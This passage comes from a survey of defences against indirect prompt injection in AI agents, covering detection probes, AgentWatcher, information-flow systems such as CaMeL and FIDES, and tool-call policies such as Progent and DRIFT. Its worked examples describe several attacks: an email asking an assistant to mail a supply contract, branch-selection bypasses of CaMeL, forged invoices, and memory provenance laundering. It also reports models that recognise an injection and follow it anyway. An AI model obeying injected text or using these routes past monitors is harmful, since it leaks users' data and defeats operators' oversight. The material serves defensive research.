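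This is harder for an office assistant whose scope changes with every request, because no fixed list would cover its out-of-scope requests. Wang and colleagues tested users' typed requests and images, not emails an agent reads during a task. PVDetector is much better suited to the shop chatbot that writes history essays than to the contract request.

### Recognising an attack and following it

A model can recognise that an email contains an attack and follow it anyway. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict from an agent's hidden states whether it had just read an injection. Gupta and Tembey cite its results for Qwen3-8B on 634 steps where the agent had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive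 action.

Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two open models, Qwen and Gemma. They tested each model on 2,000 attacks and the same 1,000 harmless inputs. Every input had the same layout, with the trusted task and the outside content clearly marked. To make the test harder, they replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with variants that worked, mostly by adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. In the final sets, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

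The table gives each signal's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of attacks from harmless inputs.

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen3.6-35B: successful attacks | Qwen3.6-35B: failed attacks | Gemma-4-26B: successful attacks | Gemma-4-26B: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving to outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
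| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | Whether the model represents outside text like an operator's message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | Whether the input contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts, such as "fraud", in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

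Attention Tracker was the best signal for successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was the best for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model strongly recognises a blatant injection as an attack, which helps it reject the injection. A subtler injection may produce less recognition and more compliance. Attention Tracker does well on successful attacks because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

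PIShield is better for recording attempts than for stopping a model that is about to comply, where Attention Tracker is the better choice. The overall score alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. Across all the attacks on Gemma, Attention Tracker scored only 0.707, against 0.935 for PIShield, because most of those attacks failed.

The added sentences could account for some of the difference, since about 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma came from the replacement process. But on Qwen the share was only about 7%, and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was about as large. Differences in length, wording or type of attack could also contribute. The clear boundary between task and outside content may also make attention easier to measure than in a real agent's history. The study set no thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms Attention Tracker would raise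 while catching, say, 95% of successful attacks.

A probe that separates clean from contaminated inputs well may also be detecting something other than malicious content. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined probes on a model that operates a computer from screenshots in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. Their control tests did not support the simple conclusion that the probe had detected malicious content, because features such as the text's length and position or the screen's appearance might explain part of the score. To rule this out, a test needs harmless inputs that resemble the attacks in these respects.

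### Finding the passages behind an action

AgentWatcher uses attention to find the text behind an action and then has a language model judge that text. It works in five steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. An attribution model, by default Llama-3.1-8B, processes the user's task, the outside text and the proposed action. For each token of outside text, the detector averages the attention it receives from the action's tokens, across all layers and heads.
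3. The detector finds the stretch of ten tokens with the highest average attention and keeps it along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after.
4. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, roughly 630 tokens in all.
5. A monitoring model reads the passages, the task, the action and a list of rules. It gives a short explanation and a verdict, and copies out any injected instruction it finds.

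The detector keeps the surrounding text because models often gather information about a whole sentence at a few tokens, such as full stops. The highest attention may therefore fall next to an instruction rather than on it.

On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of two attacks from 22% to 1% and 0%, while benign task success fell only from 73% to 71%. On WASP, which tests web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2% with no loss of benign task success. When a model summarised long government reports, AgentWatcher reduced the success rate of a direct injection from 86% without a defence to 6%.

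The monitoring model seems to provide most of the protection. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded just as rarely when it read all of the outside text instead of the selected passages. Selecting passages helped more in some tests with long inputs. On a code-completion dataset, for example, it reduced the success rate of direct injections from 10% to 3%.

The rules matter more for the contract request. The standard list of exemptions for agents that use tools includes one for instructions from a source named in the user's task, and this exemption could clear the request. An operator can delete it, but the monitor might then block more of the helpful instructions that tasks require.

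AgentWatcher did well on AgentDyn, where many tasks depend on such instructions. No attacks succeeded, and when there was no attack, a GPT-4o agent completed 48.3% of its tasks. For this test only, the researchers added a rule that the mere presence of personal data is not an injection. Operators may need to make similar adjustments for their own deployments.

An AgentWatcher check takes about 8.2 seconds, so the researchers recommend running it only before risky actions, such as sending data or executing commands. Under that policy, the omission of late deliveries would go unchecked. AgentWatcher can also treat an agent's final answer as an action, and might then find the passage that caused the omission. MELON can't do this because it compares only tool calls.

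### Who can use each method

Operators often reach a model only through its developer's interface, which returns text and tool calls but no activations or attention weights. The methods differ in how much of a problem this is:

| Method | What the operator needs | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection and DataSentinel | A separate detecting model | One short model run per text |
| MELON | Permission to run the agent's model again | About twice as many model calls |
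| Attention Tracker | The agent model's attention weights | A slower run, because fast implementations don't return these weights |
| PVDetector and probes | The agent model's hidden states | Very little once the direction or probe is ready |
| AgentWatcher | A separate open model for attribution and a monitoring model | About 8 seconds per check |

An operator that runs an open model on its own computers can use any of these methods. With a closed model, only the developer can use Attention Tracker, PVDetector and probes, unless it gives others access to the internal signals.

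AgentWatcher avoids this by taking attention weights from a different model, Llama. The weights indicate which passages Llama connects with the action, but the agent's own model may have relied on other passages. The substitute still worked well on AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the success rates of the two attacks from 46% and 48% to 1% each, and benign task success fell from 62% to 58%.

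## What does tracking where each piece of data came from add?

AgentWatcher has to estimate which passage prompted an action, because a model has already processed the email and the manager's request together. Software around the model can instead record where each piece of data came from when it arrives, and keep that record attached as the data moves through the deployment. If the assistant then tries to send the contract, the record will show that an outsider's email was in the input that produced the call.

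This is called *information-flow control*. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s to control where programs send sensitive data, and several groups have recently adapted it to agents.

### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data carries a provenance label with two parts. The *integrity* part records whether the data comes from a source the operator trusts, and the *confidentiality* part records who may read it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A stranger's web page is untrusted and public, while the supply contract in the company's files is trusted and secret.

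A value computed from several inputs takes the least trusted and most secret label among them. In symbols, if z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

Here ℓ is the label, and ⊔ (read "join") picks the more restrictive value for each part. A summary of nine trusted emails and one untrusted email is therefore untrusted.

A confidentiality label can also list the permitted readers. The join of two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

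Language models make it harder to track where data came from because nobody can say exactly which parts of the input influenced an answer. The safe default is to treat all of a model's output as derived from all of its input.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a paper from Microsoft, describe two rules that they consider enough for most practical cases:

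- *Trusted action*: the call may go ahead if the decision to make it rested only on trusted data.
- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data out may go ahead if every recipient is already allowed to read that data.

Calls without significant effects, such as a mail search, are always allowed. Calls with significant effects need a trusted decision, except that those that send data out have to satisfy only one of the two rules. If a trusted decision causes secret data to be sent out, the software assumes that the user intended it.

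### The contract request, step by step

Suppose the operator labels outside mail as untrusted, and company files as trusted but readable only by staff.

1. The manager asks for a summary of the week's supplier mail. The model's input so far is trusted.
2. The model proposes a mail search, and the software allows it.
3. The supplier's email enters the model's input. The input is now untrusted, and only the supplier and the manager may read text derived from it.
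4. The model follows the request in the email and opens the contract. This only reads a file, so the software allows it. The supplier may not read the contract, which leaves the manager as the only permitted reader.
5. The model proposes mailing the contract to the supplier's colleague. The decision rested partly on untrusted data, and the colleague is not a permitted reader. The call satisfies neither rule, so the software stops it.

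No step involves judging the email's wording, so the result would be the same if the request were in Polish, encoded, or split between two emails.

The check also stops harmless calls. If the manager had asked the assistant to send the summary to the finance director, the software would have blocked that too, because the model had read outside mail before proposing the call. The check doesn't catch the omission of late deliveries, since such policies usually don't restrict what the assistant tells its own user.

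### CaMeL

One way to avoid blocking so much is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. The developer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A planning model calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. For example, the planning model can tell the software to display "email summary 1" without reading the summary.

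This leaves a gap. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan is unchanged, but the document goes to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this gap.

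The DeepMind system, CaMeL, comes from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which appeared at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, in 2026. It adds tracking to the two models:

1. The *planner* receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An *interpreter* runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a text, the *quarantined reader* extracts it in a specified format, such as an email address.
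4. The interpreter attaches *capabilities* to each value. These are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it, and they carry over to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the *policies*. One policy might allow email only to trusted recipients and ask the user about any others.

For the manager's request, the planner would write a program that searches the mail, has the quarantined reader summarise it and returns the summary. The program contains no call that sends anything, and the supplier's email can't add one because the planner never reads it. The policies are needed when the program already contains a call that an attacker can redirect, as with Bob's document.

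*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a re-run of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when the policy checks were off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack. The re-run also exposed a way around the planner's isolation. When the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool and used the file's text to select the branch. The file therefore controlled which tools ran, even though the planner had read nothing untrusted.

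CaMeL's own AgentDojo evaluation recorded two successful injections. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one was in a payment task where the user had told the agent to follow a document, a case CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

Later re-runs produced similar security results but showed a large loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 attack-free tasks (29.9%). *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) also recorded no successful attacks. With GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53% of the attack-free tasks in that study, compared with 79% without a defence. The difference between 29.9% and 53% suggests that completion rates depend heavily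 on the set-up.

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where many tasks require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds along the way. CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, so the agent can't continue when it must read a page to learn its next step.

Some of the drawbacks are easier to avoid. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs to know the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit the format, but an operator can add it once for each tool.

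### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that allows more flexibility in what the planner may read. FIDES hides a piece of data only if adding it to the planner's input would make that input's label more restrictive. When a mail search returns ten emails, for example, the planner might see the trusted timestamps but only variable names, such as "email 3 body", in place of the untrusted text.

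The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also *inspect* the variable, which puts the variable's text into the planner's own input. That input is then untrusted, so the policies block most consequential calls.

The quarantined model can also answer in a restricted format. Suppose a user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so it queries the quarantined model for a yes or no and inspects the answer. The answer is a single bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on it. A second query extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still make the answer wrong or supply false details, but couldn't get the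 planner to email a contract.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with no policy checks allowed 152 genuine injections, FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, and FIDES with them allowed none. The table shows the share of attack-free tasks completed.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
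| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data recovered much of the loss, except in travel, where most tools could run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't complete every task. Many of the banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid.

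The researchers labeled a field in AgentDojo's data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The perfect security score is therefore good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show that an operator who has never seen the attacks would get the labels right. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about what it read.

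A call that violates a policy can also go to a person for approval. Many agents already ask before every consequential action, and labels let them ask only when the call violates a policy. Kolluri and colleagues found that basic label tracking reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and takes the policies into account when planning. It reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

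Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But the endorsement applies to the whole email. If the manager endorsed the supplier's email so that the assistant could act on the shipping date, the contract request would become trusted too.

### AuthGraph

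Tracking where each piece of data came from lets a system trust a source for one decision but not another, which a single trust label can't do. For example, a travel-booking agent needs outside data from both its hotel search and its flight search, but a hotel listing shouldn't decide which flight it books. Surapani and colleagues describe the missing step as comparing two graphs, one of the authority available to the agent and one of where its information came from. The second graph shows whether the content that led to a tool call should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority.

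AuthGraph, the system that Wang, Li and Tian propose, makes a comparison of this kind:

1. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes down the calls it expects and, for each security-critical argument of a call that changes something, where the value may come from.
2. A second model reads the agent's full history, including any injection, and draws a graph of what the agent did.
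3. A checker compares the two. It blocks any unauthorised tool that the agent calls after the planned steps have run out. For other unexpected calls, a language model judges whether they are harmless extra steps.
4. The checker then looks for each argument's value in the results of the permitted tool.

In one example, a hotel listing contains an instruction for the agent to book a particular flight. The plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search. The checker finds only two other codes in those results, so it flags the booking. A list of allowed tools would not have caught this, because the agent used the right tool. In the contract example, the plan would include only searching and reading mail, so the call to send the contract would be unauthorised.

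With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 40% to 1%, while benign task success fell only from 79% to 76%. On AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2% and benign task success from 53% to 51%. Without the check on arguments, 18% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Tasks took an average of 9.9 seconds with AuthGraph, compared with 5.3 seconds with no defence and 49.0 seconds with CaMeL.

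AuthGraph gives up some of CaMeL's certainty to achieve this. Language models make several of the judgements, and the agent reads untrusted text. The planner is also not fully isolated. If the user asks for replies to all urgent emails, it has to read the emails before it can finish the plan. It may then choose only from tools it listed in advance, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might misuse those. They exclude attacks that change only the agent's answer, so AuthGraph wouldn't address the missing late deliveries.

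### ARGUS

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from requests that leave the details to outside content, such as asking an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent has to get the amount and the account from the bill, so a rule against acting on outside data would make the task impossible. But an attacker may have added a note to the bill to request a second payment, described as a service charge, to another account.

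ARGUS allows an action only if trustworthy evidence supports it:

1. It extracts three conditions from the user's request that every action must respect.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, a language model divides the text into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. A passage that makes an unsupported claim counts as anomalous, and the model can look back through a graph of earlier inputs and actions for support.
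3. Before an action that changes something, ARGUS traces each argument back to the passages behind it.
4. If any argument rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would support the same value.
5. It also checks the action against the three conditions. If either check fails, it blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify.

The electricity payment passes, but the service charge fails because nothing else supports it. Anomalous passages stay in the agent's input because deleting them made the agent less useful in early trials.

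Weng and colleagues wrote 40 tasks of this kind and attacked each in eight ways. With GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 87.5% of the tasks with ARGUS and 92.5% without it, a difference of two tasks. Under attack, the agent with ARGUS completed only 34.1%, slightly fewer than with no defence, so it often failed the task even when ARGUS stopped the attack. On AgentDojo, ARGUS reduced attack success from 38.1% to 5.0%.

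Much of the protection comes from the model that marks passages. When the researchers treated every passage as benign, 25.0% of attacks succeeded. ARGUS therefore still depends on a judgement about text, although that judgement is also based on the task and the earlier evidence, not just the wording. Attackers who knew the whole design and had records of its decisions raised the success rate only to 5.9%. They raised it more, from 2.5% to 15.0%, when they used messages that one agent hands to another, because such messages normally contain claims about what someone has authorised.

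### Alerts instead of blocks

An operator can also use provenance to detect attacks without blocking anything. The software raises an alert when untrusted data reaches a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes Agent-Sentry, a system that tracks this kind of influence.

An alert based on data origin can show the source, the call and the route between them. In the contract example, it would show that the recipient's address came from a supplier's email. A text screen can show only that the email looked suspicious, and a policy check that ignores origin only that the call was unusual. An operator who must avoid blocking legitimate refunds might prefer to receive alerts and review flagged refunds later. For an irreversible action, such as sending the contract, an alert afterwards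 is much less useful than a block.

Alerts need more precise tracking than the default rule provides. Under that rule, an untrusted label on a tool call means only that untrusted text was somewhere in the model's input. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs flowed into the call. Its AUROC for detecting attacks that the agent had carried out was 0.932 with the model Granite and 0.835 with the model Gemma.

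### When everything becomes untrusted

Without that precision, labels tend to spread to so much data that they become useless. Suppose the assistant keeps one long conversation with the manager. After it reads one outside email in the morning, everything it writes for the rest of the day is labeled untrusted. The software then has to block or raise an alert for nearly every consequential call.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, call this *label creep* and studied whether better system design could prevent it. They simulated, without language models, teams of agents sharing tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Some calls introduced sensitive data, and every agent that handled the data kept the data's label. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

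Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because the data didn't pass through intermediaries. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped, as did using more agents, although this created more connections to monitor. But labels spread even when every agent could pass data directly to the agents that needed it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone isn't enough, so deployments also need a safe way to remove labels. They measured labels, not failed tasks, so the simulation doesn't show how much work real agents would lose.

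Removing labels safely is difficult because any token in a model's input may weakly affect any later one, as *GIF* (2026) explains. A tracker that requires zero influence before removing a label can hardly ever remove one, so the alternative is to measure influence and ignore small amounts. On an agent using Qwen3-8B, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good trade, but this approach no longer guarantees that the tracker catches every real flow.

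### Who assigns the labels?

Someone also has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool requires. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also suggest that a system could upgrade a document to trusted once an injection classifier passes it. This would bring back the weakness of text screens, since a classifier might well pass the polite contract request.

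*APPA* (2026) reduces the initial work by letting operators label their tools gradually and by supporting unlabelled tools in the meantime. Someone still has to write and maintain the policies. Willison is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to agree to everything.

### Labels lost in memory

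A label protects the deployment only while it stays attached to the data. As in the attack on Copilot's memory, an agent can rewrite outside text so that it looks like the user's own history or a confirmed procedure. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this failure memory provenance laundering. For example, the assistant might read the supplier's email and save a note that renewal contracts go to the supplier's colleague. When the manager asks it to handle the renewal a month later, it might retrieve the note as company practice, with no record that it came from the supplier.

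*MemLineage* (2026) addresses the same route, in which a model summarises an untrusted source and the agent stores the summary as a new memory entry. It stores the source's label with the summary, so that rewriting a text never gives it more authority than the original had.

Resisting an injection when it first arrives may not be enough. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in a memory file, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. Agents sometimes removed the attack from their files, but they could also move risky instructions to a more trusted location.

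### Trusted sources and false statements

A label describes only the data's source, even if it stays attached, so an attacker who takes over a colleague's mailbox can get the contract request past a policy that trusts internal mail. AuthGraph has the same problem if someone tampers with the flight search itself, because the false code then comes from the permitted tool. In one attack on ARGUS, a forged invoice made the attacker's account the only one in evidence, and the payment followed logically from that evidence. Weng and colleagues suggest signed records and comparisons with other records, which would test the invoice itself.

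Labels also don't show whether a statement is true. A supplier's real shipping date and a false one both carry the label "untrusted". Zhang and colleagues add that the labels don't establish whether a source has authority over a particular subject. In their task-tampering tests, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against CaMeL and 9.8% against ARGUS, but CaMeL completed only 13.3% of attack-free tasks, compared with 78.9% for ARGUS.

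More detailed labels could help with authority. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data, and joining two labels produces a list of everyone named on either. A refund desk could then accept an amount only if the platform was its sole possible writer, which would exclude the buyer's figure of $1,074.99. The operator would still have to specify which writers may determine each argument of each tool.

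## What can a check on the proposed action catch?

Rules about tool calls are useful even when no software tracks where the data came from. The model only proposes a call, and ordinary software checks it against what the task and the deployment permit before running or blocking it. If the assistant proposes to mail the contract when the manager asked only for a summary, this policy check can block the call as out of scope without identifying the supplier's email as the cause.

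A tool call is also much easier to check than an email, because it consists of a tool's name and a few arguments in a fixed format. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls because an agent can affect the outside world only through them. A login at the start of a session can't replace this check, because a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026).

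The check can sit anywhere between the model and the service that carries out the call. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find that checks nearer the model can use more information about the task, but an agent can bypass them by reaching a tool another way. Checks nearer the service are harder to bypass but often have only the agent's credential as evidence. A sandbox around the agent can stop a command that deletes files, but it can't determine whether the manager wanted an email sent. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several positions together.

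### From a list of tools to a plan

The coarsest check is a fixed list of the tools a deployment may ever use. The assistant's list has to include sending mail because staff sometimes ask for it, so this check doesn't stop the assistant from mailing the contract. A much stricter list makes the agent useless. In *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), the agent completed none of 20 office tasks when every action that changes anything was blocked.

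A finer check chooses the tools separately for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and removes the tools that the task doesn't need. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 7.6% with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. It also made the agent cheaper to run, since the model had fewer tool descriptions to process. But the filter can only allow or remove a whole tool. If the manager wants the summary sent to the finance director, the send tool must stay, and the agent can use it to mail the contract too.

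Limits on arguments deal with this by restricting the recipient. An expected plan goes further and fixes which calls should occur and in what order. The table shows what each check does when the manager asks the assistant to send the finance director a summary of the supplier mail. In the last column, an injection makes the assistant send the director an extra email, perhaps asking for a payment.

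| Check | Contract mailed out, when the task is only a summary | Contract mailed out, when the task includes sending the summary | Additional email to the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tools | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Tools chosen for the task | Stopped | Passes | Passes |
| Limits on arguments | Stopped | Stopped | Passes |
| Expected plan | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

### A policy for the supplier mail

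A short policy with argument limits for the longer request could look like this:

```
forbid  send_mail    if attachments is not empty
allow   search_mail  if folder = "suppliers" and period = "this week"
allow   send_mail    if recipients = [finance_director]
block   everything else
```

The software tries the "forbid" rule first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches none of them.

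Suppose the assistant has written its summary and proposes this call:

```
send_mail(recipients = [finance_director], attachments = [], body = summary)
```

There is no attachment, so the "forbid" rule doesn't apply. The recipient matches the second "allow" rule, and the email goes out.

Now suppose the assistant follows the supplier's request instead. It first has to open the contract, and the software blocks that call because no rule allows opening files. If the contract were already in the model's input for some other reason, the assistant might propose this:

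```
send_mail(recipients = [supplier_colleague], attachments = [supply_contract], body = "As requested")
```

The "forbid" rule blocks it. Pasting the contract into the body would get around that rule, but the recipient still wouldn't match any "allow" rule.

The policy doesn't restrict the body, so it still allows a summary that omits the late deliveries. A rule to prevent this would be very hard to write.

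### Progent

Each rule in Progent allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model. Shi and colleagues normally use the error message, which lets the agent carry on with the user's task.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. This policy may turn out to be too narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice lists, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. The agent now needs more tools, and Progent updates the policy:

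1. A model looks at the latest tool call, without its result, and decides whether an update might be necessary.
2. If so, a model reads the result as well and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, compares the two policies.
4. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect automatically. If it adds any, someone has to approve it.

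The solver tests whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows. In the example, adding the Slack tools needs approval. Restricting the posts to the user's own Slack account, once the agent has looked it up, does not. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse.

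With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and had little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On another test suite, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

These tests automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the results, which show that GPT-4o usually writes sensible policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When Li and colleagues ran Progent with GPT-4o-mini, 9.4% of attacks succeeded, so the quality of the model probably matters a lot.

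A reviewer who examined the first policy and every expansion reduced the rate to zero. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and real reviewers may be much worse. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. In it, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

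Progent probably asks users for approval less often, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. Surapani and colleagues argue that just asking users whether to allow an action is of little use. They recommend showing the operation, its arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the operation, with an option to approve a narrower version.

### DRIFT

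DRIFT checks the order of the calls as well as their arguments, and it also cleans what the agent reads:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planning model turns the user's request into the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete it. It also writes a checklist for each call's arguments, including which values must come from earlier calls.
2. When the agent proposes a call, a validator compares it with the sequence and the checklist. A call that matches both goes ahead.
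3. If a call departs from the sequence, the validator considers what kind of tool it uses. A call that only reads goes ahead. If the call would change data or contact someone, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request. If it does, it joins the plan, and otherwise DRIFT asks the user.
4. After each call, another model, the *injection isolator*, looks in the result for instructions that conflict with the user's request. A program masks them before the text enters the agent's memory.

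The checklist catches injections that use a planned tool for something the user didn't request, such as booking a flight from London to New York when the user wants one from Paris to London. The isolator is meant to catch attacks that change no tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer. It screens incoming text rather than the proposed action, and it uses the user's request to do so.

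Li and colleagues measured each part's contribution on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They counted any question to the user as a refusal.

| Parts in use | Benign task success | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
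| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

In DRIFT, strictly enforcing the original plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer benign tasks. Most of the lost tasks were longer ones, and success fell sharply once a task needed three or more calls. Letting the validator approve exceptions recovered most of the lost tasks but more than doubled the attack success rate, because some of the exceptions it approved were attacks. The isolator then removed most of those attacks before the agent could act on them. DRIFT's good overall result therefore depends partly on a model recognising injected text.

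DRIFT also worked with a stronger agent, reducing the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 51.7% to 1.7%. An injection that told the isolator there was nothing to report raised the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini only to 2.1%. Both DRIFT and Progent did poorly on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, though DRIFT was steadier.

The exemption for reading is a weak point. During a summarising task, the assistant could open the supply contract, and DRIFT would check only the attempt to mail it. Some tools that appear only to read can also send data out, for example when an agent fetches a web page whose address contains stolen text.

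### Who writes the policy?

An operator can write the rules by hand, and Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero this way. But the manager may ask for something different every hour, and nobody can write a policy for each request in advance. Handwritten rules are most useful for limits that hold in every task, such as a ban on mailing contracts outside the company. In Progent, these rules take priority over those the model writes for the task, so the model's rules cannot permit a call that the operator has forbidden.

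Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a model write a *contextual policy* for each request. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer considers safe, such as the time, file names and colleagues' addresses, but not the contents of emails or files. The policy specifies whether the agent may use each tool, what the arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary software then enforces it.

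In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The resulting policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail because the task doesn't require that.

They compared four arrangements on the 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and averaged the results over five trials:

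| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, allowing no changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each request | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from one planted email, in which an employee asks for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Conseca allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but one email is very little evidence about security.

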